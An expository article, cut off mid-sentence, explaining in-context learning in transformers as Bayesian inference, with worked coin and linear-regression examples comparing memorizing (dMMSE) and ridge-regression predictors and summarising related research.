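# In-context learning as Bayesian inference: what linear regression and finite sets of hypotheses show about transformers

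## Background: transformers, hidden tasks and Bayes's rule

In-context learning is the ability of a neural network to adapt to a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have studied it mostly in transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. In *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) give the example of a language model that receives "up → down, low → high, small →" and answers "big". The input doesn't mention opposites, so the two completed pairs are the only clue to the task.

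One account of in-context learning holds that the network infers which task produced the examples, as Bayes's rule prescribes. Bayes's rule is the formula for updating a belief given new evidence. This account is hard to check on ordinary text because nobody can list all the tasks behind the text of the internet, which makes it impossible to compute the answer the rule would give. Researchers therefore test it with small transformers and artificial data. They choose the tasks themselves, calculate the correct prediction, and compare the network's prediction with it.

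### What a transformer computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its input is a sequence of tokens. In language, a token is a word or a piece of a word; in the experiments below, it can be the result of a coin toss or a list of numbers. The network first converts each token into a vector, 512 numbers long in the original model, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of attention and a feed-forward network.

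Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at position $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplication with its own matrix of weights. The dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ scores how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. An operation with the name softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output at position $i$ is the average of the values under these weights:

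$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}\,v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The sums stop at $i$ because a model that predicts the next token has to mask later tokens. Each position can use only itself and earlier tokens, so a single pass through the network gives a prediction at every position. A layer usually computes several such averages in parallel, each in its own head; the original transformer had eight heads per layer.

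The feed-forward network has one hidden layer. It acts on each position separately, using the same weights, and can compute nonlinear functions of the information attention has collected there. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the existing vector. After the last layer, a linear map converts the vector at each position into a prediction.

Softmax makes all this hard to analyse with pencil and paper, and theorists often drop it. In the resulting linear attention the raw scores serve as weights. For a prompt of $n$ examples,

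$$a_i=\frac1n\sum_{j}(q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j=\frac1n\Big(\sum_j v_jk_j^\top\Big)q_i .$$

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) analyses essentially this model. The weights can now be negative and need not add up to one, so the output is a weighted sum rather than an average. But the whole prompt now enters through one matrix, the sum in brackets. If the keys carry the inputs of a regression problem and the values carry its outputs, that matrix records how inputs and outputs vary together, which is needed to compute a linear fit.

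*Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) proposed a version of linear attention for speed. The computation required by softmax attention grows with the square of the sequence length, while a running sum takes the same amount of computation at every step. This version keeps the weights positive and normalized, unlike the one theorists study. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026), large language models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 now interleave linear-attention layers with full-attention ones. These models are far more elaborate than the single simplified layer for which theorists can solve the equations.

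### Learning from the prompt and learning by changing weights

Ordinary training changes a network's weights. An optimizer measures the error on a batch of data, computes how the error changes with each weight (the gradient) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The new weights affect how the network processes every later input. In-context learning does not change the weights. The examples in the prompt alter only the intermediate vectors, so they have no effect on later prompts that don't include them.

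The term "in-context learning" spread with the language model GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) put as many worked examples in the prompt as would fit, typically 10 to 100, and asked the model to continue, with no gradient updates. Fine-tuning instead trains the model's weights further on the same kind of examples. Neither method is always better. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) found that in-context learning can generalize more flexibly when both methods get the same data. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Gummadi and Terzi (2026) tested both methods on artificial formal languages. They found that fine-tuning did better on strings like those in the examples and that the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind.

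The boundary between in-context learning and training is also less sharp in the mathematics than in the definition. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that running a transformer block with a context gives the same output as running it without the context but with a small change to the feed-forward weights. This identity is another way to describe the context's effect on the computation, and the stored weights do not change. It is one reason some researchers look for a learning algorithm inside the forward pass.

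### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin's probability of heads, called its bias, is either 0.2 or 0.8. Someone picks one of the two values with equal probability and tosses the coin repeatedly without revealing the choice. The hidden bias is the latent task, which is the unobserved quantity that generates all the observations in one sequence. The prior is the probability of each task before any toss, which here is one half.

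The posterior is the probability of each task after the tosses so far. Bayes's rule computes it by multiplying each task's prior by the probability of those tosses under that task, then rescaling the results to add up to one. A head is four times as probable under a bias of 0.8 as under 0.2, and the ratio is reversed for a tail, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the odds are $4^{h-t}$ to one.

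A forecast of the next toss does not require a decision between the two biases. The posterior predictive averages the tasks' forecasts, with the posterior as weights. After heads, heads, tails, heads, the odds are 16 to 1, and the probability of another head is

$$\tfrac{16}{17}\times 0.8+\tfrac{1}{17}\times 0.2\approx 0.76 .$$

A different prior gives a different forecast from the same tosses. Suppose the bias could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the posterior predictive probability of heads is then $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$, which is 0.67 for those four tosses.

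| Tosses so far | Posterior of bias 0.8 (two-value prior) | Forecast of heads (two-value prior) | Forecast of heads (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| heads, heads | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| heads, heads, tails, heads | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on these two coins. One two-layer model received sequences with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, another received sequences with biases from the whole interval, and neither received the bias itself. They tested both on the same new sequences, all with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and measured the loss in bits, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the toss that occurred. Over 256 forecasts, the total loss was 2.293 bits lower for the model trained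 on two biases. The narrower prior gives an exact Bayesian forecaster almost the same advantage, 2.290 bits, and both figures have a standard error of 0.015.

The coin also shows how the parts of a transformer could together compute such a forecast. A head that gives equal weight to all past tosses returns the share of heads. The share and the position together determine $h-t$, so the feed-forward network only has to learn the function from $h-t$ to a probability. Feder and Urbanke propose the same design in general: attention selects and accumulates the relevant statistics of the prompt, and the feed-forward network learns the prior-dependent map from those statistics to the forecast. They offer this as a design for others to test and do not claim to have found it in their trained models.

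### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on the Bayesian account comes from the same recipe with richer tasks than a coin. The researcher fixes a distribution over tasks and a distribution over inputs, which together make up the pretraining distribution. A program draws one task, a function $f$, then draws inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and computes the outputs. It lays them out as a prompt: $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2)$ and so on. At each input the transformer $T$ forecasts the output from the pairs before it, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over all positions,

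$$\mathbb E_{f,\,x}\Big[\tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-T(x_1,f(x_1),\dots,x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

Each new sequence uses a new draw of $f$, so the weights can store what the tasks have in common, but the model can infer a sequence's particular task only from its examples. To test the model, the researcher freezes the weights, draws new prompts and plots the error against the number of examples.

What a perfect model would output depends on the loss. Under the logarithmic loss used in the coin experiment, it would output the whole posterior predictive distribution, but under squared error it would output only the mean of that distribution, as Panwar and colleagues explain.

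*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg et al., 2022) introduced this experiment for simple classes of functions. Its main case was the linear function $f(x)=w^\top x$, where $x$ and the hidden vector $w$ each have 20 components drawn at random from a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, starting with fewer dimensions and shorter prompts and gradually increasing both.

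Twenty exact examples determine $w$, since they give twenty equations in twenty unknowns. The textbook method, least squares, therefore has zero error from the twentieth example on. The transformer's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, scaled so that predicting zero for every input gives an error of 1. Memorizing the training tasks cannot explain this. Training had covered 32 million random vectors $w$, but in 20 dimensions even the closest of them lies too far from a new one to give so small an error. The network therefore extracted the new $w$, or something as good, from the prompt. Similar experiments succeeded with sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees.

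Zhang and colleagues remark that least squares is also an in-context learner, in the sense that it takes in examples and returns forecasts, as any learning algorithm does. The transformer differs in that it gets its procedure from optimization over many prompts. The linear experiment could not determine what that procedure is, because with noiseless data and this Gaussian prior, the Bayesian forecast is the same as the least-squares forecast (using the shortest vector $w$ that fits when there are too few examples to determine $w$).

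To tell such candidates apart, we need tasks for which the exact Bayesian answer is available, unlike tasks such as learning decision trees or neural networks. One suitable setting is a finite list of tasks, where Bayes's rule is a sum with one term per task, as for the coin with two biases. Another is linear regression with Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise, where the posterior has a closed formula. A researcher can also combine the two by drawing a finite list of vectors $w$ from the Gaussian and training only on those. We can then compare the network's predictions with two reference answers, one for the list and one for the full Gaussian distribution.

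### Three claims behind the word "Bayesian"

A statement such as "transformers do Bayesian inference" can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim that a transformer performs Bayesian inference can mean that it can represent the Bayesian predictor. That is, some setting of its weights computes the predictor exactly or to any desired accuracy. One can prove this by writing down the weights. In *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) do this for Gaussian process regression, which extends linear regression to curves. In their construction, the attention layers run an iterative solver for the mean and variance of the forecast, and a small feed-forward network converts these into probabilities for a row of intervals. The error in the mean and variance shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.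 Despite the word "Learn" in the title, this result is only about what the architecture can represent. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) construct weights for linear regression in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, and they note that their bounds give a size sufficient to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it.

It can also mean that training arrives at the Bayesian predictor. In theory, it should, given unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect optimization, but real training has none of these. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) also distinguishes what training should produce in principle from what a finite transformer actually does. A network may be able to represent the Bayesian predictor without learning it, and only a trained model or a theorem about training can show whether it does. The coin experiment provides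 such evidence, though for a very small problem.

The strongest interpretation is that some quantity inside the model encodes a posterior over tasks, and that the model computes its forecast from that quantity. Correct forecasts are not enough to establish this. Before the first toss, for example, both priors in the table give heads a probability of 0.5, although one allows only two biases and the other allows every possible bias. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) make the general point in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that different posteriors over the task can lead to identical predictions.

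It is hard to test for an internal posterior with the two-value coin, because the forecast is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the posterior probability of the higher bias. Any network with the right output therefore encodes the posterior trivially, even if it only looks up a number for each value of $h-t$. Feder and Urbanke state that, for their own models, agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation. To establish it, a researcher has to examine the intermediate vectors, alter them and watch the forecast change, or find behaviour that a single next-token forecast does not determine.

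## Exact answers for a finite list of tasks and for linear regression

The two reference answers for linear regression, one for a finite list of tasks and one for a Gaussian distribution, differ only in the prior. As in the experiment of Garg and colleagues, a hidden vector $w$ turns Gaussian inputs $x_j$ into outputs, but now there are $d$ dimensions and each output contains noise:

$$y_j=w\cdot x_j+\varepsilon_j,$$

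where the noise $\varepsilon_j$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The prompt contains $n$ examples and a new input $x$ with unknown output $y$, and the calculation may use $\sigma^2$ and the prior over $w$. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, derive both answers for this setup, and their main experiments use $d=8$, $\sigma^2=0.25$ and up to 16 examples.

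Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean of $y$ given the prompt. To see why, take any forecast $h$ and split its expected error into two parts, as *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) does:

$$\mathbb E\big[(h-y)^2\mid\text{prompt}\big]=\big(h-\mathbb E[y\mid\text{prompt}]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(y\mid\text{prompt}).$$

The variance does not depend on $h$, so the error is smallest when $h$ equals the conditional mean. Because the noise has mean zero and $w\cdot x$ is linear in $w$, that mean is $\hat w\cdot x$, where $\hat w$ is the posterior mean of $w$. Averaging the predictions over the posterior is therefore the same as predicting with the average weights, and we only need to find $\hat w$ for each prior.

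Bayes's rule also needs the likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed outputs under each candidate $w$. If $w$ is the true task, the residual $y_j-w\cdot x_j$ is exactly the noise in example $j$. Multiplying the Gaussian densities of all the residuals gives, up to a constant,

$$L(w)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^n (y_j-w\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

The constant and the density of the inputs are the same for every $w$, so they cancel when we normalize the posterior.

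### A finite list: the memorizing predictor

Suppose $w$ is one of $M$ known vectors $w_1,\dots,w_M$, all equally probable. The posterior probability of each vector is its likelihood divided by the sum of all the likelihoods, and the posterior mean is

$$\hat w_{\text{list}}=\sum_{i=1}^M p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{L(w_i)}{\sum_{l=1}^M L(w_l)} .$$

Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "memorizing predictor" for any Bayesian predictor whose prior is the list of training tasks.

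The weights $p_i$ are a softmax of the summed squared residuals, each multiplied by $-1/(2\sigma^2)$. When the noise is large, the weights are close to $1/M$ and the estimate is close to the average of the list. When the noise is small, the vector that fits best gets nearly all the weight, even if it fits only slightly better than the others. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) notes that with no noise, the estimate is the listed vector with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

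### A Gaussian prior: the generalizing predictor

Now let $w$ come from a standard Gaussian, whose density is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert w\rVert^2/2)$. Write the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs as a vector $y$. The posterior density is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

$$p(w\mid X,y)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2\big)\Big).$$

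The expression in the inner brackets is quadratic in $w$. Completing the square turns it into

$$(w-\hat w)^\top(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)(w-\hat w)+\text{const},\qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

The posterior is therefore a Gaussian with mean $\hat w_{\text{ridge}}$ and covariance $\sigma^2(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$.

This estimate is the same as that of ridge regression, which chooses the $w$ that minimizes the sum of squared residuals plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large coefficients. The two coincide because the mean of a Gaussian is also the peak of its density, and the posterior peaks where $\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ is smallest. Here $\lambda=\sigma^2$ because the prior has variance 1. With a prior variance of $\tau^2$, it would be $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, so noisier data or a narrower prior moves the estimate closer to zero.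 As the noise goes to zero, ridge regression becomes least squares, which is the Bayesian answer in the noiseless experiment of Garg and colleagues.

Wurgaft and colleagues call a Bayesian predictor generalizing if its prior is the wider distribution from which the training tasks came. They also apply the distinction between memorizing and generalizing predictors to urns with unknown proportions of different balls. There, the memorizing predictor weights the urns from training by their likelihood, while the generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each type of ball, as the uniform prior did for heads and tails.

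### A worked example in one dimension

Take $d=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, and let the list contain the slopes −1, 0.5 and 2. The prompt has one example, $x=1$, $y=1$. The residuals under the three slopes are 2, 0.5 and −1, with squares 4, 0.25 and 1. Dividing by $2\sigma^2=0.5$ gives exponents of −8, −0.5 and −2, and so likelihoods of 0.0003, 0.6065 and 0.1353. After normalization the weights are 0.000, 0.817 and 0.182, and the estimate is

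$$0.000\times(-1)+0.817\times0.5+0.182\times2\approx0.773 .$$

In ridge regression, $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ are both 1, so the estimate is $1/(1+0.25)=0.800$. The table shows what happens when the same example is repeated.

| Times seen | Weights on −1, 0.5 and 2 | dMMSE | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.000, 0.817, 0.182 | 0.773 | 0.800 |
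| 2 | 0.000, 0.953, 0.047 | 0.571 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.000, 0.989, 0.011 | 0.516 | 0.923 |
| 10 | 0.000, 1.000, 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.976 |

After one example, the two estimates nearly agree, but they come from very different posteriors. Ridge regression gives a normal distribution centered around 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The finite list puts all its probability on two slopes, 0.5 and 2. Their probability-weighted average happens to be close to 0.8 because one noisy observation leaves some doubt about which slope is right.

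Each further repetition of the example multiplies the odds of 0.5 against 2 by $e^{1.5}\approx4.5$, because 0.5 is closer to the observed slope of 1. The memorizing predictor therefore moves towards 0.5, while ridge regression moves towards 1. If the true slope is 1, the memorizing predictor cannot reach it with any amount of data, because a slope that is not on the list has zero prior probability and therefore zero posterior probability. The posterior settles on the nearest listed slope, even if that slope fits the data poorly.

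Each predictor is optimal for prompts from its own prior, so ridge regression isn't better in general. If the slope does come from the list, 0.571 is the best possible estimate after two examples, because outputs of 1 are then most likely noisy outputs from a slope of 0.5. The list can also make estimates much more accurate. If the true slope had been 2 and the single example $x=1$, $y=2$, the memorizing predictor would have estimated 1.984 and ridge regression 1.600. Only experiments can show which predictor a trained transformer follows.

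### What the predictors need from the prompt

Both predictors use the prompt only through two sums. Expanding the squared residuals gives

$$\sum_{j}(y_j-w\cdot x_j)^2=y^\top y-2\,w^\top(X^\top y)+w^\top(X^\top X)\,w .$$

The term $y^\top y$ is the same for every $w$ and cancels in the normalization. The weights of the memorizing predictor are therefore

$$p_i\propto\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(w_i^\top X^\top y-\tfrac12\,w_i^\top X^\top X\,w_i\Big)\Big),$$

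and the ridge formula contains the same two quantities, $X^\top X=\sum_j x_jx_j^\top$ and $X^\top y=\sum_j y_jx_j$. They are the sufficient statistics of the problem: with $\sigma^2$ known, they hold everything in the examples that bears on $w$. This is true for any prior, because the examples affect the posterior only through the likelihood.

In eight dimensions, the sums contain 44 distinct numbers (36 in the symmetric matrix and 8 in the vector) however long the prompt is, while sixteen examples contain 144 numbers. Each new example adds a term to each sum, so the order of the examples makes no difference. A network that matched either predictor exactly would give the same forecast for any two prompts with the same sums and the same new input. Attention can accumulate such sums, as with $X^\top y$ in the earlier formula for linear attention.

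Raventós and colleagues use the same expansion for a prior between the two extremes, which replaces each listed vector with a narrow Gaussian centred on it. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of $M$ ridge-like estimates, each shrunk towards its own listed vector instead of towards zero. As the variance of the Gaussians goes to zero, the posterior mean becomes the memorizing predictor.

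Besides the prompt, ridge regression needs only $\sigma^2$ and the formula. The memorizing predictor also needs the list of tasks, which is $Md$ numbers, or 262,144 for 32,768 tasks in eight dimensions. To estimate how complex each predictor is, Wurgaft and colleagues compress its code together with any tables it requires, using four standard algorithms, and take the smallest result. The table of tasks makes the memorizing predictor more complex as $M$ grows, while the generalizing predictor stays the same size.

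### Why a long list approaches ridge regression

Suppose the listed vectors are themselves independent draws from the standard Gaussian, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. Dividing the numerator and the denominator of the dMMSE formula by $M$ turns both into averages over these draws:

$$\hat w_{\text{list}}=\frac{\frac1M\sum_i w_i\,L(w_i)}{\frac1M\sum_i L(w_i)}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\mathbb E[w\,L(w)]}{\mathbb E[L(w)]}=\hat w_{\text{ridge}}\qquad(M\to\infty).$$

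By the law of large numbers, each average tends to its expectation under the Gaussian. The ratio of the expectations is the posterior mean under the Gaussian prior, which is ridge regression. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues state this limit for a fixed prompt in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They also compute the loss of both predictors on prompts from tasks on the list and find that the gap between them shrinks as $M$ grows. At any finite $M$, a predictor can still reduce its expected loss on the training tasks by specializing in them.

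The dMMSE formula is the same as that of importance sampling, a standard statistical method that approximates a posterior by drawing candidates from the prior and weighting them by their likelihood. Results about how many draws are needed therefore also apply to how long the list of tasks must be. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, describe a common check on such an approximation, the effective sample size $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. It equals $M$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single candidate has all the weight. In the example above, it falls from 3 before any observation to 1.43 after one and 1.10 after two, when one task has nearly all the weight.

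Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the required number of draws is roughly $e^{K}$. Here $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how far the examples have narrowed down the possibilities. For regression with a standard Gaussian prior, its average over prompts is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\ln\det(I+X^\top X/\sigma^2)\big].$$

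With $d=8$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, this is about 6 after four examples and about 15 after fifteen, which correspond to lists of several hundred tasks and about three million. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the theorem's lower bound is for the hardest quantity to average, and dMMSE computes only the mean. Still, the same list can be long enough for the early predictions in a prompt and far too short for the later ones, because the posterior shrinks with more examples to a small region that may contain no listed task.

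The problem gets much worse in higher dimensions. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) analyses very long prompts, for which the memorizing predictor picks the listed vector closest to the true one. Its extra error on a new task is then proportional to the squared distance between those two vectors. The paper's calculation implies that, for long lists, this error falls only as $M^{-2/(d-1)}$. Halving it requires multiplying the number of tasks by $2^{(d-1)/2}$, about 11 in 8 dimensions and about 46,000 in 32. Ridge regression has the same expected error on listed and new tasks because it doesn't use the list.

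Raventós and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations with a list of $2^{20}$ (about a million) tasks. They raised the dimension from 8 to 32 and scaled the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio fixed. As the dimension rose, the difference between the predictions of dMMSE and ridge regression on new tasks grew steadily.

### Few examples in many dimensions

A longer prompt can therefore make the two predictors differ more on a new task. On a task from the list, their predictions converge, because both estimates approach the true vector as the number of examples grows. Carroll and colleagues point out that the difference on listed tasks is largest early in the prompt, especially when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

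When $n<d$, the inputs span at most $n$ directions, and the examples contain no direct information about $w$ in directions orthogonal to all the inputs. The ridge estimate is zero in those directions because the Gaussian prior has mean zero and treats the components of $w$ as independent. When $w$ comes from a finite list, its components are not independent, so evidence about one direction can identify the whole vector, including its components in directions the inputs don't cover.

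Suppose the list in two dimensions contains only $(1,2)$ and $(-1,0)$, again with $\sigma^2=0.25$, and the prompt has one example, $x=(1,0)$ with $y=1$. The example measures only the first component, so ridge regression estimates $(0.8,0)$ and predicts 0 for the new input $(0,1)$. The memorizing predictor assigns almost all the probability to $(1,2)$, because $(-1,0)$ would leave a residual of 2, and it predicts 2.00. After several examples in each direction, ridge regression gives nearly the same answer without using the list.

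Carroll and colleagues checked this position by position, in eight dimensions with a noise variance of 0.125. They used prompts from a single task that was on all their lists and compared the losses across list lengths. The losses varied most over the first five positions. They note that many regression algorithms give the same forecast late in a long prompt, so they train and evaluate their transformers on every position rather than only the last.

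## The view that in-context learning is Bayesian inference over tasks

The case for the Bayesian view starts from the training data. In the standard experiment, the network receives each training sequence but not the task that generated it. Among all the training sequences that begin with the same prompt, the share from each task is that task's posterior probability given the prompt, so the outputs that follow the prompt occur with the frequencies of the posterior predictive. With the two coins from the earlier example, 16 of every 17 sequences that begin heads, heads, tails, heads come from the coin with bias 0.8, and the next toss is heads in 76% of all sequences with that beginning. A network that learns these frequencies makes the same predictions as Bayes's rule, even though it isn't given the rule, the prior or the list of tasks.

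In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) make this argument for meta-learning, the practice of training a system on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones. They call the training sequences "Bayes-filtered". The average over tasks in Bayes's rule is often too hard to compute directly, but training needs only samples. The network does the averaging once, over many training sequences, and then produces each forecast with little computation, which statisticians call amortized inference. Ortega and colleagues conclude that such a system behaves "as if" it had a probabilistic model.

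### The optimal forecast under log loss

Let $c$ be a prompt, $y$ the next output, $p(y\mid c)$ the posterior predictive and $q(y\mid c)$ the model's forecast. The model's log loss is $-\log q(y\mid c)$. Adding and subtracting $\log p(y\mid c)$ and averaging over the training distribution gives

$$\mathbb E[-\log q(y\mid c)]=\mathbb E[-\log p(y\mid c)]+\mathbb E\Big[\log\frac{p(y\mid c)}{q(y\mid c)}\Big].$$

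The first term on the right does not depend on the model. It is the uncertainty that remains about the next output after the best possible use of the prompt. To evaluate the second term, fix the prompt. In the training data, $y$ then has the distribution $p(\cdot\mid c)$, so the term equals

$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid c)\log\frac{p(y\mid c)}{q(y\mid c)}\Big]=\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\big)\big],$$

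the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the posterior predictive. This divergence is never negative. Since $\ln u\le u-1$, with equality only at $u=1$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p\,\ln\frac qp\le\sum_y p\Big(\frac qp-1\Big)\le 1-1=0,$$

where the sums run over the outputs with $p>0$. The divergence is zero only if $q=p$ for every output. The posterior predictive is therefore the unique minimizer of the expected loss, on every prompt that training produces with positive probability. Training adds up the loss over all positions in a sequence, and the argument applies at each position separately.

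After heads, heads, tails, heads in the two-coin example, the irreducible part of the expected loss is 0.787 bits. A model that predicts heads with probability 0.67, which is the probability under the uniform prior, has an expected loss 0.033 bits higher on this prompt.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proves the identity for a network that predicts one hidden label from a set of examples. Feder and Urbanke use it for sequences, and Aswadi and colleagues express the same objective as the divergence between two distributions over whole sequences. The identity also implies that the difference in loss between two models equals the difference in their average divergence from the posterior predictive, so researchers can tell which model is closer to the posterior predictive even when they cannot compute it.

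### The optimal forecast under squared error

For regression, let $f(x)$ be the true output without noise, $M$ the model's forecast and $B$ the posterior mean of $f(x)$ given the prompt. The split of squared error used to derive the two regression predictors applies here too, and averaging it over prompts gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-M)^2\big]}_{\text{in-context risk}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(M-B)^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(x)\mid\text{prompt})\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}} .$$

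*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) builds its theory on this identity. Measuring the error against the noisy output instead adds the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to the second term and leaves the Bayes gap unchanged.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the Gaussian prior and the single observation $x=1$, $y=1$ give the slope a posterior mean of 0.8 and a posterior variance of 0.2. Least squares estimates a slope of 1, so at a new input $x=1$ its expected squared error is $0.2+0.2^2=0.24$. Better training could remove the 0.04 by moving the prediction from 1 to 0.8, but only more examples can reduce the 0.2, which falls to 0.024 when the prompt contains the same example ten times. Averaged over prompts, posterior variance never rises as the prompt gets longer.

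Squared error constrains only the mean of the forecast, so a model can have a Bayes gap of zero and still contain no information about how uncertain the posterior is.

### Networks trained for inference

Ortega and colleagues illustrated their argument with a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1. An ideal forecaster for this coin needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far, which means it can treat "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" as the same state. The researchers trained a small LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory vector, on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted the memory vectors along their two main directions of variation, the points formed a lattice much like that of the possible head and tail counts.

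Minimizing the loss does not require this arrangement. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network may keep different memory states for histories that should produce the same forecast, and that different random starting weights can lead to different arrangements. They also note that the posterior predictive converges to the true distribution as the sequence grows, while the posterior need not converge. For example, if two tasks generate identical data, a model cannot distinguish them from any prompt, and it doesn't need to in order to predict well.

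*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the argument on prediction tasks and on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and their computations were also similar, in the sense that one system could approximately simulate the other.

Müller and colleagues turned the theorem into a statistical method. To build what they call a prior-data fitted network, they draw a task from a chosen prior, draw a data set from the task, hide one or more labels and train a transformer to predict them from the rest of the data. They repeat this with fresh data sets throughout training. Given a real data set, the trained network approximates the posterior predictive distribution in one forward pass. The method works for any prior that can be sampled,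 whereas the usual alternatives require a density. Markov chain Monte Carlo needs the posterior density up to a constant, and variational inference needs the joint density of tasks and data.

Two changes adapt the transformer to this job. The network has no position vectors, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the forecast, just as it doesn't affect the exact posterior for independent examples. For regression, the output is a histogram whose bins are equally probable under the prior, so the forecast can take almost any shape.

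One test used Gaussian processes, a family of random curves, with unknown smoothness and scale, for which the posterior predictive has no closed formula. The network had a lower loss than two standard approximations, so by the identity above it was closer to the Bayesian answer. It was also more than 200 times faster than either. Aswadi and colleagues report that TabPFN, which grew out of this method, is the state of the art for prediction on small tables of real data. In-context learning is Bayesian by design here, because the developers choose the prior and train only on data drawn from it.

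### Prompts that look unlike the training text

GPT-3, by contrast, learned from ordinary documents, which seldom look like a list of worked examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* whether Bayesian inference could still explain GPT-3's in-context learning. In their model of text, each document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that determines how the text tends to continue. A biography often moves from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a language model has to infer the concept from the text so far.

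A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", with line breaks instead of commas, uses part of this pattern. But biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable under every concept. The standard theorems about posteriors assume that the data come from the distribution the model describes, so they do not apply here.

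Formally, each concept $\theta$ specifies a hidden Markov model. This is a process with a hidden state that changes at random from one token to the next and determines the probabilities of each token. A prompt contains $n$ examples of $k$ tokens each, all generated under a concept $\theta^*$, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. The posterior odds of another concept against $\theta^*$ are

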